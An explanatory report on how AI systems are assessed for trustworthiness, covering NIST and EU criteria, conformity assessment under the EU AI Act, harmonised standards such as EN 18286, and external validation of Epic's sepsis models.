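# Assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy: the lack of standard procedures and the case for documentation and continuous monitoring

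## What does it mean to assess an AI system for trustworthiness?

Assessing an AI system for trustworthiness means judging systematically, against stated criteria, how far people should rely on it. Developers do this before they sell a system, buyers before they adopt one, and independent bodies when a law or contract requires an outside opinion. Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety, where engineers have long checked boilers, lifts and medical devices against written requirements. For AI, the criteria usually cover safety, fairness, privacy, openness about how the system works, and accountability when it fails. Public bodies on both sides of the Atlantic have published similar lists of these properties, but none has produced a generally accepted procedure for establishing whether a particular system has them.

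A hypothetical hospital tool can help explain these terms. Every hour, it estimates how likely each patient on a ward is to deteriorate within the next day, and it alerts a nurse when the estimate passes a set level.

### The model and the system around it

The *AI model* in this tool is the trained component that takes in pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results and outputs a probability. The *AI system* is the model together with the software, data, people and rules around it in actual use. Here, that includes the link to the patient records, the level at which the alarm sounds, the nurse who sees it, and the hospital's rule about how quickly she must go to the bedside. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that build or use AI, similarly calls AI systems "socio-technical"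 because their risks depend partly on who operates them and in what setting.

Suppose the model catches 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and raises a false alarm for 10% of those who will not. On a ward where 50 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, it produces 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so roughly three alarms in ten are genuine. On a ward where 10 in 1,000 deteriorate, it produces 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Nurses there would answer about twelve false alarms for every real one, and might reasonably stop hurrying. The model is less useful on the second ward even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same on both, so an assessor who examined the model alone would miss the difference.

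The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system more narrowly, as a "machine-based system" that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, so the nurse is not part of the system. But Article 3 of the Act also defines a system's *intended purpose*, which includes the specific context and conditions of use stated by its maker. A legal assessment therefore cannot entirely ignore the ward. The same article distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the *deployer*, who uses it in its own work. Here the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, but a hospital that built the tool for its own wards would be both.

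### Which properties count

*Trustworthiness* is the degree to which a system deserves to be relied on, judged on properties such as reliability, safety, security, fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Two lists of such properties recur throughout the field. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, sets out seven requirements under the general demand that AI be lawful, ethical and robust. In the United States, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework, lists seven characteristics. The two lists line up roughly as follows when applied to the hospital tool.

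| Question about the hospital tool | European Commission guidelines | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Does it flag the right patients, and do so consistently? | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable |
| Could a failure hurt a patient, and is there a fallback? | Technical robustness and safety | Safe |
| Can it withstand an attack or a broken data feed? | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient |
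| Can staff learn how it works and why it flagged this patient? | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Who answers for a missed patient? | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Are patient records safe from misuse? | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Does it work as well for one group of patients as for another? | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
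| Can a doctor or nurse overrule it? | Human agency and oversight | No separate heading |
| What does it do to society and the environment? | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate heading |

The lists differ most visibly in the last two rows. NIST discusses human intervention under other headings but does not list oversight as a separate characteristic, and it has no equivalent of the European requirement on society and the environment. NIST arguably treats accuracy more precisely, because it makes "valid and reliable" the base on which the other characteristics rest, whereas the European group placed accuracy and reliability under a broad heading with security and fallback plans. The American list is not final. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework, and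 a revision is in progress.

In both lists, strength in one property does not make up for weakness in another. NIST says trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so excellent privacy protection does not compensate for missed patients. The properties can also conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy where data are sparse. In a hospital, data are likely to be sparse for small groups of patients, so improving privacy may reduce fairness. Assessors can measure the size of such a conflict, but the measurement does not determine which property should take priority.

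Some of these properties are also easier to measure than others. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 63 publications, sorted them by the seven European requirements, and found the most developed metrics under fairness. For the other six, it could often offer only starting points. An assessor of the hospital tool could readily compare the share of deteriorating patients it catches among men and among women, but would find it harder to quantify accountability.

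### Testing, auditing and certifying

*Assessment* is a broad term for any structured judgement of a system against stated criteria. More exact terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that the international standards organisations ISO and IEC wrote for all kinds of products, services and organisations.

*Testing* determines one or more characteristics of an object by following a procedure, such as running the hospital tool on ten thousand old patient records and counting the hits and misses. In an *audit*, the auditor collects evidence to determine how far the object meets requirements set beforehand. This evidence may include test results, design files and interviews with the developers. *Conformity assessment* is any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, so it includes testing, auditing and several other activities. *Certification* is a written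 statement by an independent body, after assessment, that the object fulfils the requirements. If the provider makes the statement about its own product, it is called a *declaration*.

A test produces a measurement, which becomes a verdict only when someone compares it with a requirement. ISO/IEC add that requirements "can be detailed or general". The hospital tool could therefore be certified as "appropriately accurate" or as catching at least 80% of deteriorating patients on adult wards. Both would be genuine certificates, but the second would be much more useful to a hospital.

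There are three kinds of assessor. In a first-party assessment, the provider assesses its own system. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone acting in the users' interest does the work. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. A consultant who works on the software company's behalf and under its control is a first-party assessor, while regulators who protect consumers count as second-party because they represent users. An outside body can take the provider's fee and still be independent in this sense, as long as the provider does not control it. This independence does not guarantee that the body is impartial, meaning free from bias or conflicts of interest.

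Under the EU's AI Act, conformity assessment means demonstrating whether a *high-risk system* meets the Act's requirements for such systems, which are the strictest it sets short of a ban. Depending on the type of system, the assessor is either the provider or a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's edition of the 2024 text, lets most providers outside the regulated product sectors, such as companies that sell software for ranking job applicants, assess their own systems. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, who does the assessment depends on whether *harmonised standards* exist and have been applied. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that has applied them in full may choose self-assessment, but where no standard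 or substitute specification exists, a notified body must assess the system.

Harmonised standards carry a further legal advantage, the *presumption of conformity*. A product that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the subject explains that the authorities must then prove otherwise. Delay in preparing these standards was among the reasons for *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

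The hospital tool would probably take a different route, because software that supports clinical decisions is usually a medical device. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that most AI-based devices of this kind need a notified body under medical device law and so remain high-risk after the 2026 changes. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects a single procedure to cover both the device rules and the AI rules, with the AI obligations applying from August 2028.

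### Judging the organisation or judging the product

An assessor can look at how a company works or at what its product does. For the hospital tool, a process assessment would check whether the software company has a written rule for testing each update, whether a named person approves releases, and whether anyone reads complaints from hospitals. A product assessment would measure how many deteriorating patients the current version detects.

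A company with exemplary procedures may still release a tool that misses half the patients on a ward unlike those in its training data, and a careless company may produce a good tool by luck. Evidence about procedures is still useful, because a product test covers only one version under the conditions of the test, whereas orderly procedures give some reason to expect that the company will also check the next version properly. But a certificate for a company's management does not show that its product works. Buyers can easily mistake it for such proof, since the certificate may appear beside the product on the company's website.

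The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house scientific service, observed in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that existing international work on standards tends to focus on the organisation that uses AI and on risks to that organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. For the software company, a missed patient may mean a lawsuit or a lost contract, and the company could insure itself against both without making the patient any safer. The JRC therefore wanted the European standards to add a product-centred view.

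Assessors often combine the two approaches. Under the Act's procedure for notified bodies, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body examines both the provider's quality management system (its arrangements for design, development and testing) and the technical documentation of the particular AI system. *Documentation* is the written record of a system's purpose, data, training, tests, limits and changes. The assessor learns more about the product from it, but reading the provider's test results is not the same as repeating the tests.

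### What a standard procedure would have to fix

A *standard procedure* is a published method that specifies an assessment in enough detail for independent assessors to reach similar verdicts on the same system. The nearest term in the ISO/IEC vocabulary is a conformity assessment *scheme*, a set of rules that describes what is being assessed, identifies the requirements and provides the methodology. But a scheme can be so general that two competent assessors could still reach different verdicts. To prevent this, a procedure would have to settle six matters. Not everyone thinks a single procedure should settle them. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method that organisations would use to design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

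A standard procedure would have to define what is being assessed. For a hospital alarm tool, this means specifying the version number, alarm level, data source and type of ward, and deciding whether the assessment includes the nurses' response. One assessor might run the model on stored records and approve it, while another watches the ward, sees staff ignoring the alarms, and rejects it. Neither would have made an error, because they would have assessed different things.

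The procedure would then specify the tests, including which patient records to use, how many, and from which hospitals, presumably ones that played no part in the training. It would also have to define deterioration, because an assessor who counts only deaths will get a different detection rate from one who counts every transfer to intensive care, even if the software is identical. NIST recommends test data that represent the expected conditions of use, and suggests that accuracy figures may include separate results for different segments of the data. Other properties need other kinds of tests, such as an attempt to break into the system or a trial in which nurses have to recognise a false alarm.

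A *threshold* turns the results into a pass or a fail. Lowering the hospital tool's alarm level catches more patients but also produces more false alarms, so a threshold for one means little without a threshold for the other. The procedure might demand that the tool catch at least 80% of deteriorating patients and keep both the false alarms per shift and the gap between patient groups within set limits. These numbers can't be calculated without judging how much staff time a hospital should spend to avoid one missed patient. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and the JRC doubted that standards could prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system.

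The fourth matter is the assessor, who must be competent and independent. Someone who understands machine learning but has never worked on a ward may not notice that the tool raises an alarm only after the nurses have called a doctor. The procedure would state which skills the team must have and which ties to the software company disqualify a member. It could also require *accreditation*, in which an authoritative body confirms that an assessment organisation is fit for its work.

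A standard report format would let a hospital compare two tools. Each report would list the tool's version, the test data, the results for each patient group, the statistical uncertainty, the failures and the conditions to which the verdict applies. Stating those conditions prevents a good deal of misuse. Without them, a hospital might assume that approval for adult wards also covers the children's ward, where normal pulse and blood pressure are different.

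Finally, the procedure would name the events that require a new assessment. For example, the 2024 text of Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the hospital tool on new data could qualify, unless the provider had described the retraining in advance, as the Act allows for systems that continue to learn.

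But the rule concerns changes to the system, and the hospital may change while the software stays the same. The laboratory may buy new equipment that gives slightly higher readings, or a better treatment may mean that readings which used to precede a crisis no longer do. Specialists use the term *drift* for a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can make earlier test results invalid. Because the software has not been modified, the rule would not prompt a new assessment. The hospital would learn of the problem through *continuous monitoring*, which means measuring a system repeatedly or continuously after it has gone into use. The procedure would have to state how large a fall in performance requires a new assessment.

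## Why are such assessments considered necessary?

A procedure that settled all six matters would take a lot of work to write and follow, so it is worth having only if the people who depend on an AI system have no easier way to find out what they need to know. They might read the developer's own test results, rely on competition to drive out bad products, or check for themselves any decision that goes against them. Each of these alternatives has failed in well-documented cases, though not always for the reasons that supporters of assessment give.

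### When a developer's figures do not hold elsewhere

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It produces a new score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

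In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. They reported an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and at the alert level they examined, the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and about 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. It added little to what the doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

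Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two AUROCs in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way can score well by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after doctors had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the useful one for a hospital. The two AUROCs therefore measure different things, and a hospital that read only the information sheet had little chance of noticing the difference.

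According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic began developing a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and the new version adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic released it in 2022. It used a different type of algorithm, and each hospital could tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new model outperformed the old one at every site, and its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

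False alarms remained common. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. That level was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results. Measured performance also still depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts and obtained an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used.

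External validation sometimes confirms developers' figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 studies of Epic's products. Epic's deterioration index, which does much the same job as the hypothetical hospital tool, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic reported. The original sepsis model and the tools for predicting readmission and death fell below Epic's range. The deterioration index's AUROC also ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 across sites and patient groups, so a hospital could not assume that the pooled figure would apply to its own wards.

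Few medical AI products are thoroughly evaluated. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), a review of the research literature, found external or multicentre validation in only 5.5% of the records it examined in detail. HealthDay (2026) reports that, by one count, only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

### Buyers and the market for lemons

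A hospital that cannot test products itself could still rely on the market if makers of good products earned more than makers of bad ones. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed how markets can fail to reward quality in this way, using the example of used cars. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one (a "lemon"), but the buyer does not.

To put his argument in dollars, suppose that used cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and that each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every sale could then benefit both sides. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000 for it. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better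 remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is now worth only about $560 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold.

The problem matters even if trade does not collapse entirely. When buyers judge by average quality, a seller who improves quality raises the average for everyone but receives only a small part of the reward. Akerlof expected such markets to shrink and the quality of their goods to fall. He also described institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licensing.

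*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper that argues for independent certification, applies this reasoning to AI. A company that pays for a safety team and for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make its system fail) uses the same marketing language as a competitor that pays for neither. Buyers discount both companies' claims equally, so the careful company cannot charge more and has less reason to remain careful.

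There is good evidence that the quality of AI systems varies in ways buyers cannot see. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* describes a study in which Ahmed Maiter of Sheffield Teaching Hospitals and colleagues ran seven commercial devices on the same 5,235 chest X-rays from one British centre. Of the 72 patients with a confirmed, visible tumour, the most sensitive device detected 56 and the least sensitive 15. A maker may deliberately accept a low detection rate to avoid false alarms, which some hospitals would want, but that would not explain the differences in AUROC, which ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 and does not depend on where the maker sets the alert level. The researchers warned that without comparative information hospitals risk choosing inferior devices.

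A product's category is not a reliable guide either. Developments Today's *General-purpose AI outscored specialized clinical tools* reports that three general-purpose models outperformed two products built for clinicians on three medical benchmarks.

The evidence that investors cannot recognise quality is weaker. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% thought they had enough in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, but 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance questions in general, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, an article by the survey's research lead.

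The sample was small and largely self-selected. Reframe Venture, which ran the survey with two partner organisations, appealed for respondents in its newsletter and hoped for 100. It also offers investors training and a due-diligence tool for responsible AI, so it has an interest in finding that they lack expertise. In *Pioneering VC Survey*, written for one of the partners, Fehlinger (2026) presented the same results as evidence of an investment opportunity. The answers are also opinions, so they show that some investors doubt their own judgement, but not that careful AI companies raise less money.

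Akerlof's model also fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that a car's owner knows what the car is worth, whereas an AI developer may not know how its product will perform at the next hospital. Epic could have published everything it knew about its first sepsis model and still been unable to predict how well it would perform in Michigan. When neither the developer nor the buyer knows how well a product will work, greater honesty from the developer is not enough, and someone has to run new tests.

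Where the developer does know more than buyers, it could simply tell them. According to the *full disclosure principle*, which lecture notes from MIT call roughly the inverse of the lemons principle, if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best one does so, the next best has to follow, and buyers soon assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Papakonstantinou and colleagues object that AI disclosure doesn't meet these conditions. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives material to regulators, competitors and people who might sue it, which it could avoid by saying little. Buyers also have limited reason to believe voluntary statements, because nobody verifies them. This is a fair description of the incentives, and it supports verification by an outsider more strongly than it supports any particular certificate.

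### People who cannot check a decision

A hospital can decline to buy an AI system, but a patient, a job applicant or a public employee usually has no say in which system an organisation uses and may have no way to find out whether it made a mistake.

The public school district in Houston, Texas, scored teachers with a statistical model that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results, and it used the scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The model was simpler than most modern AI, but the software company SAS kept the model's code as a trade secret. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, and the district did not verify them. The district also told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change their colleagues' results.

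In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court held that the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct, and allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. It rejected a separate argument that the model was too inaccurate to use. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The court never established whether any particular score was wrong, and nobody could have done so without access to the code and data.

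A strong reason to have an independent assessor is that the assessor can examine a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement, which an individual teacher cannot. But confirming that a model works well on average does not help a teacher whose pupils the school has recorded under the wrong name. She also needs to see her own data and have someone correct it.

In a 2025 Pew survey that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 59% of Americans and 55% of the AI experts questioned had little or no faith that companies would build and use AI responsibly. Supporters of assessment often treat this distrust as a problem that certificates could solve, but it would be a poor result if a certificate raised confidence in the first sepsis model. Assessment should help people trust good systems more and bad ones less, and general survey questions about confidence cannot show whether it does.

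### Costs, delays and false assurance

Assessment also adds costs for providers. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the provider of an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having compliance verified, or roughly 5% to 9% of the price in total. The study behind the estimate put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. A large medical device company already has such a system, but a start-up with one product may not, and the fixed cost is a much greater burden for it. These figures are forecasts from before the law was passed, and actual costs may differ considerably.

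The harm caused by delay is harder to estimate. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's second sepsis model performed better than the first at all four health systems studied, yet more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025. If a mandatory assessment had delayed the second version by a year, the hospitals waiting for it would have used the worse one for that year. An assessor who considers only the harm a new system might do will overlook the harm done by whatever it would replace.

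The investors in the venture-capital survey complained more about unclear requirements, scope and timelines than about the cost of compliance, according to ImpactAlpha. This supports having a clear procedure, although investors do not do the compliance work themselves.

A favourable assessment can also mislead. Hall (2026) notes in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* that all seven devices in the lung cancer study carried the CE mark, which signifies that a product meets the European Union's legal requirements. The mark does not rank products, so a hospital that treated it as evidence of comparable quality could have bought the device that detected 15 of 72 tumours, and might have checked less carefully because of the mark. Maiter and colleagues add that even experienced radiologists may hesitate to overrule a device, partly because they worry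 about being held accountable.

The danger grows if the certifier is weak. Akerlof remarked that a certifying institution must be credible, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that the industry could capture the bodies that assess it. They want certifiers to publish their methods and conflicts of interest, and someone to check periodically whether different certifiers reach consistent verdicts.

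The usual reply to the objection about cost is that effort should scale with risk. The AI Act, for example, sets stricter rules for high-risk systems. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose tiers of certification. The lowest tier relies on records that many responsible companies already keep, and each higher tier requires stronger evidence of real-world benefit. However, their best examples of companies with such records are the leading AI laboratories, which could afford assessment anyway, so the proposal is less reassuring for start-ups.

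Scaling an assessment to the risk also requires someone to judge that risk beforehand, and the risk depends on how people use the system. Epic sells a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. In the studies that Patel and colleagues pooled, it achieved an AUROC of 0.62, against the 0.77 that Epic reported. A light check would probably be enough for a clinic that uses the scores to choose which patients to phone with a reminder, since a wrong score wastes a phone call. If another clinic double-booked the appointments of patients with high scores, those who did turn up could wait hours or go home untreated, so that clinic would need much better evidence that the same model works.

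## Which standards exist, and what do they leave unspecified?

The second clinic could not look up how accurate the model must be before staff double-book patients on its advice, because no standards body has published such a figure. It would, though, find several standards on how an organisation should manage its AI, and some guidance on testing. As of December 2026, the claim that AI has no standard procedure is therefore too broad. Standards bodies and lawmakers have largely settled how a provider should organise its work and who may check it, but they have prescribed few tests and almost no pass marks. The European Union has gone furthest in giving AI standards legal force, so its law is a good place to see which parts of a standard procedure exist.

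### How a European harmonised standard is made

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more of the three recognised standards organisations. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, private bodies that had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts on the committee write the text. Commission officials attend as observers, explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write or vote on the standard.

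The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity applies only from then on. A company may show that it complies with the law without using the standard, but it then has to persuade the authorities that its own method is good enough. If the European Parliament or a member state objects after publication, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

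In the same reply, the Commission wrote that it checks whether a standard's content matches the law but may not otherwise interfere with the technical substance. This limit matters for AI because Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a number. If anyone sets a number for a particular kind of system, it will probably be the experts on JTC 21 or the provider itself.

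### Missed deadlines and postponed rules

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts began work while the law was still changing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the August 2025 deadline set in the Commission's revised request of June 2025.

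Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them with very little time to spare. According to the Official Journal, the Parliament adopted its position on the amending law on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The two institutions signed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old date. The European Union now has two starting dates for high-risk systems:

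- **2 December 2027** for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers as examples.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as robot-assisted surgery.

In the recitals, which give their reasons, the lawmakers blame delays in the standards and in setting up the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the rules. They also mention delays in the *common specifications*, which the Commission can write itself when standards bodies fail to deliver. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. More time does not address her main complaint, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. But the standards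 bodies did need more time to produce the missing standards, which is a narrower problem.

The postponement also means that more systems may never go through the assessment. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could go on selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

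### What the first harmonised standard requires

By October 2026, one of the requested standards, EN 18286:2026, had completed the whole process. It covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that it took legal effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

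CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes a framework for all sectors that covers governance, control over the system's life cycle, documentation and consistency in how a provider develops and maintains its systems. A harmonised standard normally has an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the law, and the presumption of conformity covers only the matched provisions. For EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC point mainly to Article 17 of the Act.

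Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep written policies and procedures on many subjects, including design control, data management, risk management, the reporting of serious incidents, and the division of responsibility among managers and staff. They must also cover how the provider will examine, test and validate the system before, during and after development, and how often. The article does not specify which tests to use or what results a system should achieve.

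Suppose the maker of the hospital alarm tool decides to test each new version on 200 old patient records and to release it if it catches half the patients who deteriorated. An auditor could confirm that the company has written this rule down, assigned someone to apply it and followed it every time. A good auditor would also ask why the company thought 200 records and a 50% detection rate were enough, and the company's risk management procedure should contain an answer. But Article 17 gives no figure that the auditor could use to overrule that answer.

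CEN-CENELEC's announcement that the standard "changes everything" is therefore too strong. Following EN 18286 gives a company legal certainty about its management system, which is useful, especially for a small firm that would otherwise have to guess what an authority expects. But the company must still show by other means that its product meets the requirements for the system itself. According to the European Commission's 2025 request, those requirements are in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

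According to the European Parliament's timeline, all the other requested standards were still in development in October 2026, including those on risk management, data quality and bias, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, and conformity assessment. The draft cybersecurity standard is dated July 2026 in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* (2026). The equivalent draft of EN 18286 is dated January 2026 in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), about nine months before the Commission cited the final version. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be ready around April 2027, well before the December deadline. This rough estimate rests on only one precedent, however, and experts may find it harder to agree on how to measure robustness than on how to keep records.

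### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act has two basic routes to conformity. Either the provider assesses its own system, which is called *internal control*, or a notified body assesses it. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, map these routes to the different types of high-risk system. They work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own names.

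| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as education, employment and law enforcement | The provider |
| Biometric systems, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, where these do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body, with exceptions for some public authorities |
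| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law prescribes |
| AI in products under the laws in Annex I, Section B, such as vehicles | No assessment under the AI Act itself |

Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. For a hiring tool, the company that wrote the software would choose the test data, the measure of fairness and the pass mark, and then decide whether the tool passed. A regulator may investigate later, but an employer buying the tool has no independent assessment to consult.

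Under the rule for biometrics, publishing the remaining harmonised standards could reduce the amount of outside assessment. Only the quality management standard has been cited so far, so no maker of face recognition software could yet claim to have applied harmonised standards for all the requirements. If the rules applied today, every maker would need a notified body. Once the remaining standards are in place, makers may choose to assess themselves instead. That might be reasonable if the standards contain precise tests, since a provider would then have less room to favour its own product, but it would be harder to defend if they mainly describe good procedures.

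Jacobs and colleagues criticise how the Act borrows from older laws for AI in products. Such AI counts as high-risk on this route only if the product's safety law already requires an outside assessment. Legislators usually based that requirement on the hazards of the product as a whole, often long before anyone considered adding machine learning. Where the older law lets manufacturers assess a product themselves, a learned safety component inside it is not high-risk on this route, however badly it might fail. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the classification does not adequately account for risks specific to AI. They also doubt that all the borrowed procedures are suitable for assessing AI.

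The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which already covered vehicles. The Commission must now write comparable AI requirements into the machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards under that law exist, manufacturers may rely on the ones written for the AI Act.

The law has become more exact about the competence of notified bodies. The amendment added a list of codes that defines what each body may assess. Some codes refer to product laws, some to biometric uses, and others to the underlying AI technology. An authority can therefore approve a body for medical devices without implying that it understands every kind of AI found in them. The law is less definite about what the body must do once it has the file. Under the 2024 text of Annex VII, a notified body that is dissatisfied with the provider's tests must carry out "adequate tests" itself.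 Two competent bodies could reasonably disagree about what that involves for the hospital tool, and so reach different verdicts.

### International standards and national schemes

Outside EU law, the best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. Any organisation can ask an independent body to certify that it meets these requirements. The standard lists 38 controls, one of which requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its systems and by what criteria. An organisation may leave out controls it considers irrelevant if it explains why in a statement of applicability. Two certified companies may therefore have adopted different controls, so a buyer should ask for that statement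 along with the certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001 closely resembles EN 18286, but the Commission has not cited it under the Act. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives no presumption of conformity, although a certified company will probably have much of the paperwork that EN 18286 requires.

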